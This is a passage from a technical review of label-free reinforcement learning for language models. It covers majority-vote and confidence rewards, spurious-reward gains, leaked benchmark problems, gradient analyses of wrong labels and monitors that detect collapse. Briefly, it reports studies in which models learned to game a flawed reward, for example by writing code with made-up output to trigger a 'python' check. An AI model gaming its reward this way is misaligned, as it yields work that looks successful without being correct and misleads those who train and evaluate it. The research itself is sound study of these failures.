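Faithfulness alone doesn't explain the results in the other subjects. On science, all the models had high faithfulness scores, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama scored about the same. The variety among faithful responses did match the results in all three subjects. It is a plausible measure of how many real ways of solving a problem a model has, but the comparison covers only two or three models per subject, so the match could be a coincidence.

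Little of the improvement in the eight-problem runs also depended on the content of the training problems. Training on eight mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, and training on eight science problems raised it by 25.3. The model can't learn much mathematics from eight science problems, so most of this gain must come from ability, or answering habits, that it already had.

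### Giving Llama the missing preparation

The best evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which Rahman and colleagues modified the base version of Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They first trained some copies on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all copies on solutions to the same 43,500 mathematics problems, with a long reasoning trace before each solution for some copies and no traces for the others. The table shows the results of then training each version with a majority-vote reward.

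| Preparation | With reasoning traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| No extra mathematical text | Modest gain | No gain |
| 52 billion tokens of mathematical text | Largest gain | No substantial gain |

The ordinary instruction-tuned model did not improve. The version with both kinds of preparation also did best when the model had only eight labeled problems and when 70% of the labels were wrong.

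This experiment holds the model family fixed, so training can add a good part of whatever separates Qwen from Llama. It also complicates the structural reading. Mathematical text presumably gave the model more knowledge, but without reasoning traces, that knowledge was not enough for majority voting to work. The model also had to be able to use that knowledge in its sampled responses.

The experiment can't show that faithfulness was the cause. Training on the traces made the model's reasoning more faithful, but it also made the responses much longer, and the traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions alone. The preparation also required labels, because Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer.

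### Before and after fine-tuning

A comparison by He et al. supports the same conclusion. They trained two Qwen and two Llama models on DAPO with majority voting. More than 80% of the distilled Qwen model's rewards were correct throughout training, while for Qwen2.5-1.5B this share fell almost to zero by step 200. Among the Llama models, fine-tuning delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

The Llama pair is the cleaner comparison because the Tulu model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek made its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it differs from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematical pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

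The effect of fine-tuning varied across the full set of 11 models. The instruction-tuned Qwen model collapsed about as early as the base model, with every response agreeing by step 180, while the instruction-tuned Llama model lasted longest in its family. At least for Qwen, then, instruction tuning is a poor substitute for reasoning training in delaying collapse.

Larger models weren't more stable either. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training stayed stable about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. If prior ability were all that mattered, the larger models should have lasted longer. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to wrong rewards.

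He and colleagues nevertheless propose measuring a model's prior ability by how long it takes to collapse. Their "model collapse step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training with gold labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every model with gold labels. They describe the test as needing no gold labels, but checking whether a reward is correct requires them.

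### Confidence rewards on code

Since majority voting is hard to apply to code, Jin and colleagues tested only confidence rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They trained on 6,753 competition programming problems and compared the results with those of GRPO using real test cases.

In the main experiment, which used the distilled Qwen model, confidence rewards did well at first. With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps with rewards from real tests. But by step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer under all four confidence rewards, and had lost most of their reasoning. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

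After training with self-certainty, the model was also more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and its confidence distinguished the two less well than after training with real tests. Zhao, Kang and colleagues had found the opposite on mathematics, where confidence separated correct from incorrect answers more clearly after training with INTUITOR than with gold labels.

Confidence training also didn't give a useful head start. Fifty steps of self-certainty training followed by 40 steps with real tests reached 15.1%, no better than using real tests from the beginning. Starting the real-test training from step 105 instead gave 12.0%.

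Jin and colleagues then repeated the comparison on other models and added a random reward for two of them. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench in percent. The distilled Qwen model could write longer responses in these runs than in the main experiment.

| Model | Real tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |
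| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 | – |

For the first two models, confidence rewards were not reliably better than random ones. On Qwen3-4B, however, self-certainty beat rewards from real tests by almost seven points, and the advantage lasted until the end of training. The two were about level on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

Jin and colleagues attribute the exception to model capacity. That seems doubtful, since the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed much like the smallest one. Qwen3-4B also belongs to a newer generation, and without a random-reward run we can't tell how much of its improvement came from the confidence signal.

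### Gains from almost any reward

Some models seem to improve no matter what the reward is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on each of several rewards, which carried less and less information. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| Response receives a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
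| It matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting did almost as well as gold labels, but it beat random rewards by only 5.7 points. Reporting only the first two rows would have made majority labels look far more informative than they were.

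Other families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B made clear gains only with correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from the informative rewards but not the spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but, with a few exceptions, not the others. However, *TTRL* reports a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of the responses contained code.

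More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, raising the share of responses that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so responses with code, responses without it, or both must also have become more accurate.

In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards can favor one habit over another. Clipping is the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average until a probability leaves this range, and clipping then allows only pushes back toward it. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains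 it in both directions. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping limits only decreases and its probability rises on average. The same is true of any token with a probability above about 0.83, so random rewards can sharpen a model without providing any information.

This problem doesn't affect Rahman and colleagues' results, because they made only one update per batch of responses. No probability had changed when that update was calculated, so clipping had no effect.

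Some Qwen models can improve even without a reward. Tianle Wang of CityU Miao Lab got the 24-point gain on MATH-500 described earlier by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem with only a bonus for higher entropy, which reproduced a result from earlier work on one-example training. Gao and colleagues got a similar gain in the 7-billion-parameter version by lowering entropy. Since raising entropy also works, greater confidence can't be a necessary part of the explanation. Perhaps many small disturbances are enough to move these models away from a bad way of responding.

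Changing only the prompt can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, so the default score is a poor baseline.

### Leaked test problems

Qwen models may also have memorized some of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems on which they succeeded.

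| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. The three test sets with high scores are the ones that studies of label-free training use most.

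To see whether spurious rewards work on problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Few responses would match the long decimal answers exactly, so they gave partial credit for being close. For a response a and correct answer b, the reward was

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards or wrong majority answers, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement. When the researchers rewarded errors, accuracy collapsed.

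Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems cause the gains from spurious rewards. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A habit such as reasoning in code may help less with long arithmetic, and the correct reward gave partial credit. They did not test ordinary majority voting or entropy rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether those work on new problems.

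Two other studies address the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that the researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, and concludes that clipping with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to memorized answers. But its analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which could also happen if the model had learned to reason better.

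### Which label-free results survive

The results most in doubt are the gains by Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, which include TTRL's headline results and many of those for confidence rewards. The models did become more accurate on these tests, but it is unclear how much the label-free reward contributed, since random rewards, a different prompt or memorized answers could account for much of the change. Shao and colleagues found that on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, every reward except gold labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

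Some gains are hard to attribute to leaked problems. Agarwal and colleagues' token-entropy reward doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on Minerva, though the model could reproduce almost none of those problems. One-shot entropy minimization also worked on a model with decontaminated pretraining data. In both cases, better formatting could still explain the gain, or a random reward might have done as well.

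Training on majority answers has also improved models outside the Qwen family. Huang, Gu and colleagues improved PaLM with ordinary fine-tuning, and Prasad and colleagues improved Llama 3 with preference training, so GRPO's clipping can't explain either gain. Both groups also weighted their training toward answers with large majorities, which may have helped. These seem to be the strongest positive results, although neither study included a random-label control.

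The failures are easier to trust than the gains, because leaked answers and easy formatting improvements should make training look better than it is. These effects can't explain why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse or why the distilled Qwen model stopped reasoning about code.

There is less evidence from other subjects. EMPO's improvement on MMLU-Pro shows that gains can extend beyond mathematics, but the experiment used a Qwen base model and had no random-reward control. Rahman, Jin, He and their colleagues all used problems with checkable answers, so we can't infer much from their results about open-ended work in medicine or law.

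### Prior ability and intact image content

Strong prior ability might help language models in the way that intact image content helps vision models when a photograph is blurred. The best evidence for this analogy comes from the Qwen pair on science and the Llama preparation experiment. In both cases, Rahman and colleagues compared models from one family and found that more relevant training made majority voting work better.

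Comparisons between Qwen and Llama are much less informative. The families differ in their pretraining data, the way they answer and probably their exposure to the tests, and researchers have often compared a base model from one family with an instruction-tuned model from the other. Comparisons between subjects have a similar weakness. The distilled Qwen model was stable on mathematics and collapsed on code, but He and colleagues used majority voting as the reward for mathematics, while Jin and colleagues used confidence for code.

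The analogy also needs a better definition of prior ability than how often a model finds the right answer. Rahman and colleagues selected problems that each model could already solve some of the time, with a similar spread of success rates across models, but the outcomes still differed greatly. Majority voting depends on whether a model's wrong answers vary or keep repeating, which a success rate doesn't measure.

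## Why training on wrong majority answers can still help

Majority-vote training often corrects answers that the model's majority vote had wrong. TTRL, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. A vote adds no information about the problem it labels, so the corrections must come from training on other problems, even though some of those also have wrong labels.

### Gains from problems with wrong labels

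He et al. ran two experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base to test whether training on wrong answers can still help. In one, they trained the model separately on each of six MATH-500 problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, using 100 updates per problem. The reward was average log-probability rather than a majority vote. The model's greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right.

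These two test problems were a favorable choice, because they were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, and the highest-reward response was usually correct on both. The experiment therefore suggests that becoming more confident on one problem can make a model more confident on another, which helps if its confident answer to the second problem is right. It gives no reason to expect a benefit on problems where the confident answer is wrong.

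In the other experiment, which did use votes, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer made up more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model on these problems, using majority votes over eight responses. One or two votes matched the true answer at a few early steps, and none did after step 100. The model still became more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC. Press and colleagues' image classifier similarly improved when it adapted only to images it had misclassified.

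This result comes from one small Qwen model, and He and colleagues did not test a random or format-only reward for comparison. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, deliberately incorrect rewards also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy, while the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low.

### The update as a sum over prompts

Wilson, Huang and Huang, in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the puzzle comes from looking at one prompt at a time. A training step adds up the gradients from many prompts and makes a single change to parameters that all of them share. For prompt i, with responses yᵢⱼ and advantages Aᵢⱼ, the gradient and the batch update are

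gᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∇log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ), and G = Σᵢ gᵢ.

The gold update, G_gold, uses advantages computed from the correct answers. The majority-vote update, G_mv, uses the same responses but with advantages computed from the votes. A prompt with a correct majority contributes the same gradient to both, so the updates differ only on prompts with wrong majorities.

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

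G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + M.

Here β is the shrinkage. If β is 0.1, the model moves 90% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels. M is the misdirection, and its relative size is R = |M| / |G_gold|. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model in a different direction.

In a large batch, a wrong label has little influence even on its own prompt. Wilson and colleagues measured how much a small training step changed a model's output on one prompt, and what share of that change the prompt's own gradient would cause alone. With 64 or more prompts in the batch, the share was below 1% on the three models they tested. They measured change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small change, so taking the square root gives a share closer to 3–9%, which is still small. With only eight prompts, the share was between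 3% and 30% before taking the square root.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 prompts on which the majority was wrong but some responses were right. According to a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of these prompts. Nearly all of this benefit came from the other prompts in the batch, which helped about as much with majority labels as with gold labels.

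### When label errors cancel

Whether the other prompts help depends on how their errors add up. If B vectors have typical length s and their average alignment is ρ, the squared length of their sum is

B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Alignment is roughly the average cosine between pairs of vectors. If it is zero, the vectors add like the steps of a random walk, and the length of the sum grows with √B. If they share a direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to B. Applying this to the errors and to the gold gradients gives

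R² = ε × (sₑ² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

- ε is the fraction of prompts with wrong majority labels, so εB is the number of errors in the batch.
- sₑ and s_g are the typical lengths of one prompt's error and of one prompt's gold gradient. The error here is only the part perpendicular to the gold update.
- ρₑ is the error coherence, the average alignment between the errors on different prompts.
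- ρ_g is the average alignment between gold gradients on different prompts.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and that errors and gold gradients have equal length. Suppose also that gold alignment is 0.022, the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts with correct majorities. The table shows the misdirection R for unaligned errors and for errors with a coherence of 0.045.

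| Prompts in batch | R, coherence 0 | R, coherence 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

With eight prompts, coherence hardly matters because there are too few errors to cancel or accumulate. With 2,560 prompts, unaligned errors turn the update only about 4° away from the gold direction (assuming no shrinkage), while aligned errors turn it about 23°. Larger batches would not help much in the aligned case, since R cannot fall below ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), which is 0.43 here.

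Even an alignment of 0.045 matters, because the gold signal is also weakly aligned and both build up over hundreds of prompts. The error rate affects the size of the misdirection, but not whether a larger batch can remove it.

### Majority-vote and gold updates in practice

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same responses. Even two gold updates from different prompts are far from parallel, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. They therefore split the prompts into random halves, compared updates across the halves, and corrected for this noise:

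corrected cosine = cos(vote, gold) / √(cos(gold, gold) × cos(vote, vote)).

The result estimates how closely the two updates would align given an unlimited number of prompts. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. All the models below were measured before any training.

| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
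|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the expected update from majority-vote labels points in the same direction as the update from gold labels, within the precision of the data. The estimate is more precise for the small Qwen model than for Llama, where the intervals allow a difference of about 20°.

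Errors on different prompts were also nearly unaligned. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine similarity was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a purely random reward, and it stayed this low after 10 and 20 training steps.

The main comparison leaves out prompts on which every response has the same gold reward, because they have no gold gradient. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 prompts. Some of them are presumably problems the model never solved, on which a vote can still reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues restored these prompts, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes on unsolved problems therefore add considerable noise at ordinary batch sizes, even if it averages out in the long run.

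### Error structure and error rate

If coherence is what matters, two rewards with the same number of errors should be able to produce very different updates. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by flipping about 20% of the gold rewards, at random in one version and by length in the other. The length-based version marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

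| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Error coherence | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Length-rule flips | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, corrected for length | – | 0.042 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.054 | 0.98 |

Flipping rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same number by the length rule nearly destroyed it. When the length rule flipped about 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

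The last three rewards are slightly but measurably below 1. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to preferences that recur on every prompt. Self-certainty always favors confident responses, and a reward model always favors the kinds of response it has learned to prefer. A majority vote differs from the gold answer only where the majority is wrong, and those errors are mostly specific to the problem.

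Error coherence can't be the whole explanation, because the learned reward model had more coherent errors than the length rule but a far better cosine. A shared error does little harm if it is small or lies mostly along the gold direction, so coherent errors are a warning sign, but how serious they are depends on their direction.

The self-certainty result also varies between models. After correction for length, its cosine was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. This fits the small gains that Agarwal and colleagues found when training Llama on confidence, although these two Llama models were instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not.

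In theory, if each reward flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update, so 20% flips leave 60% of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling training as competition between correct and incorrect ways of reasoning. The outcome depends on the chance that the checker accepts a correct response minus the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. If this difference is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, incorrect reasoning takes over.

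Results from full training runs are mostly consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and, with some probability, reversed the test results of every response to a prompt at once. Reversing 20% of these groups lowered the score by less than one point, although the uncertainty range included a loss of almost three. Reversing the results of individual responses at a rate of 10% seemed to do more damage than reversing whole groups at that rate, perhaps because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. Noise can therefore hurt training even when it preserves the average direction.

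Systematic errors in the reward can do much more harm than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and gave full reward to any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models learned to begin with it and stopped improving at a lower accuracy. When it was "python", they learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Random errors in the same setting only delayed learning.

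The "python" result also shows a limit of measuring errors before training. The rule caused very few wrong rewards at first, and they became common only because the model learned to trigger them. Majority voting can be exploited in the same way, since a model earns full reward by answering 1 to every problem. An untrained model almost never does this, so its errors would look unaligned until it found the shortcut.

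*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, also concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

### Repairs on new problems

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on majority-vote labels and on gold labels, using the same 256 prompts at each step. The majority vote was wrong on about two-thirds of the prompts. They then tested the model on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data.

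Before training, the majority vote over 64 responses was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. Chance variation between votes would explain some of this, since 7% of the majorities that were wrong in one set of 32 responses were right in another set from the same model. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. The model had not voted on these problems during training, so the corrections must have come from changes to shared parameters.

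Majority votes still gave less improvement than gold labels. The table shows accuracy on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Before | Majority votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@1, points | – | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| maj@64, % | 74.7 | 77.2 | 84.5 |

Training on votes produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on gold labels did, but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably, as the sharpening account predicts. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap, so noise within each batch was probably not the cause.

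One possible cause is that small errors accumulate from step to step. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at steps 3 to 11 and found an average cosine of 0.030 between them, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk. By the formula for adding vectors, this alignment would begin to dominate the total error after roughly 33 steps, beyond the end of the run.

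That alone would not cause collapse. If both alignments stayed constant, the gold signal would accumulate faster than the error, and the ratio of error to signal would settle at about a quarter of its single-step value. A model would collapse only if its errors became larger or more coherent than they were in these runs. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, models collapsed after hundreds of steps, and nobody has measured error coherence over a run that long.

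The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as new ones, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for new labels. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixed labels kept training stable. New votes seem to give a better update at each step, while old votes seem to keep the model from learning to give the same answer to every question.

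### Answer format as another explanation

The gold and majority-vote updates could also agree because both train the model in something other than mathematics. Both give zero reward to a response without a readable final answer. In the gold run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% over the first eight steps, so part of the shared direction is probably just the model learning to give a readable answer.

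Format does not seem to explain everything. If the hard test problems followed the same pattern, an improvement of that size would have raised pass@1 from 18.5% to about 23%, but majority-vote training raised it to 37.4%. The two instruction-tuned Llama models also had corrected cosines near 1, although they had presumably already learned to follow a format. A training run with a format-only reward would have made this clearer, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compared only majority votes and gold labels.

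In *Spurious Rewards*, training on wrong labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those wrong labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that about 16% were actually correct, because the problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed these problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

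Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct labels and no better than with a reward for putting the answer in a box. Pass@k fell below the untrained model's for every k above 1. Using random numbers as labels did more harm, leaving accuracy below where it started. The model could easily reproduce its own wrong answers, so it earned more than twice as much reward as with correct labels while learning less.

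These results are consistent with the theory of canceling errors. Zhu and Kang's labels were all wrong, so there were no prompts with correct majorities to outweigh the errors. In an ordinary majority-vote run, some labels are right. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiments was only 1.5 points lower, and Rahman and colleagues found results close to those of clean training in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels.

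But Zhu and Kang weaken the case that wrong labels are useful in themselves. The 32-problem experiment by He and colleagues resembles theirs in having almost no correct labels, so its gains could come mostly from the model learning format and other general habits. The safest reading is that the model learns mostly from correct majority answers, while wrong ones often do little harm to its performance on other problems.

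### Shared misconceptions

Suppose a model habitually treats dependent events as independent. It will give wrong majority answers to many probability problems, and rewarding those answers will strengthen the same faulty step. If it instead makes unrelated mistakes on the same number of problems, the updates will mostly point in different directions.

The sharpening theorem applies equally to unrelated mistakes and shared misconceptions because it models each prompt separately, but the theory of Wilson and colleagues predicts a difference. Unrelated mistakes should cancel out in a large batch, but a shared misconception should push updates in the wrong direction at any batch size and make the model worse on new problems of the same type.

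The clearest way to test the theories against each other would be to train a model separately on two sets with equal proportions of wrong majority answers, one where the errors share a misconception and one where they are unrelated, and compare accuracy on new problems. The length rule and the "python" reward are artificial, and this test seems not to have been done with natural mistakes. Until someone runs it, label-free training looks riskiest on subjects where a model's errors have a common cause, even if its overall error rate is low.

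### Repeated prompts

Under both theories, training on the same problems many times should cause trouble. According to the sharpening theorem, each new vote raises the probability of the same majority answer. In the batch-update account, a repeated prompt contributes much the same error each time, so errors that are unaligned within one batch can still add up over many steps.

Wilson and colleagues could not test this, because their runs covered less than a quarter of the 29,000 training problems. TTRL, by contrast, revisits its problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems as three models trained with TTRL. Overall, 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

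The averages hid much of this degradation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500, although 53.8% of the problems counted as degraded. Among problems that ended up wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Once a wrong answer was winning consistently, the model rarely recovered. For Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of problems degraded and 0.4% were learned. Its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, so nearly all of the gain must have come from problems it could already solve some of the time.

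The count somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because a problem that went from occasionally right to always right did not count as learned. Still, it fits the sharpening account better than the repairs that Wilson and colleagues found on new problems do.

Repeated training on a wrong majority answer can harm a model's performance on that problem without harming it on others. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model trained repeatedly on the same 32 problems with wrong majority answers and did not get worse at other problems. Once all the responses to a problem agree, that problem stops affecting training, so a wrong answer can become permanent on one problem but have little further effect on the rest.

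The two theories mostly describe different time scales. Early in training on a large and varied set, each update mainly reflects what the prompts have in common, so the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong vote. When training uses a single prompt or repeats prompts many times, each prompt's own majority matters more, and sharpening describes the result better. The theories conflict only over whether a majority answer can change. The theorem assumes it can't, but the 13 repaired problems suggest this assumption often fails when a model is learning from other problems at the same time.

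## Detecting errors and bringing in outside checks without labels

The training reward looks much the same whether a model is settling on right answers or wrong ones. With majority voting, if 15 of 16 responses give 42, the average reward is 0.94 whether the correct answer is 42 or 32. A system therefore has to measure something other than the reward to detect a fall in accuracy.

One sign of collapse is that the model gives the same answer to every problem. A program can detect this without labels by counting how often each answer appears across unrelated problems. This check would not detect a model that gives a different wrong answer to each problem.

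### Counting predictions that change

Press and colleagues developed a more general test for image classifiers, called Weighted Flips. It uses their finding that entropy minimization pulls images into tighter clusters. Adaptation should therefore change few predictions if the network already separates the classes well, and many if its clusters are loose.

The original network classifies 1,000 images, RDumb adapts it for 1,000 steps (the point at which RDumb would reset), and the adapted network classifies the same images again. The score is

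WF = Σ cᵢ, summed over the images whose predicted class changed.

Here cᵢ is the rank of the network's original confidence in image i, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most confident. A curve then turns the score into an accuracy in percent:

estimated accuracy = 0.00036 WF² − 0.32 WF + 75.66.

Suppose 200 predictions change. If their average rank is 0.5, the score is 100 and the estimate is 47%. If the network is more confident in them, with an average rank of 0.8, the estimate falls to 34%.

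The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates for a ResNet-50. COT compares the network's outputs on the new images with its outputs on familiar ones.

| Images | Average confidence | COT | Weighted Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 23.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Photographs from ImageNet-D | 10.6 | 27.5 | 3.2 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 45.1 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
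| Images altered to fool classifiers | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| All 23 datasets | 26.0 | 8.2 | 5.75 |

On the images altered to fool classifiers, the network was almost completely confident and almost always wrong, so its confidence was useless as an estimate of accuracy. Weighted Flips had the lowest average error, mainly because it avoided most of the very large errors, but COT's estimates were more accurate on all four collections of noisy images. The same curve worked for other networks, including vision transformers, with average errors of about 3 to 7 points on ten datasets.

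Weighted Flips does not need labels for the new images, but Press and colleagues fitted the curve to datasets with known labels. The method also estimates only the original network's accuracy, so it can't show when continued adaptation starts to do harm.

In a version for language models, finding that few answers changed after training would also be weak evidence of high accuracy. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, it usually kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it.

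### An alarm for adapted classifiers

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks a network as it adapts. The monitor raises an alarm when the adapting network's average error on the new images exceeds the original network's error on its original kind of data by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 points.

The monitor flags an image when the network's uncertainty, one minus the probability of its top class, is above a threshold. The error rate is then

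error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong.

Without labels, only the share flagged is known. Schirmer and colleagues therefore measure the share "flagged but correct" on 1,000 labeled images of the original kind. They assume that on the new images this share is no larger than the original share plus the new share "unflagged but wrong". It follows that

error rate on new images ≥ share of new images flagged − share of original images flagged but correct.

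If the monitor flags 40% of the new images, and 5% of the original images are flagged but classified correctly, the error rate on the new images is at least 35%. The actual monitor also allows for sampling error, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20% if the assumption holds.

A fixed threshold would not work with Tent, because Tent lowers uncertainty whether or not the predictions are correct. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the adapted network on the 1,000 labeled images and chooses the threshold that best separates the network's correct predictions from its errors. This is probably why the monitor can detect collapse, since a collapsed network also misclassifies the labeled images.

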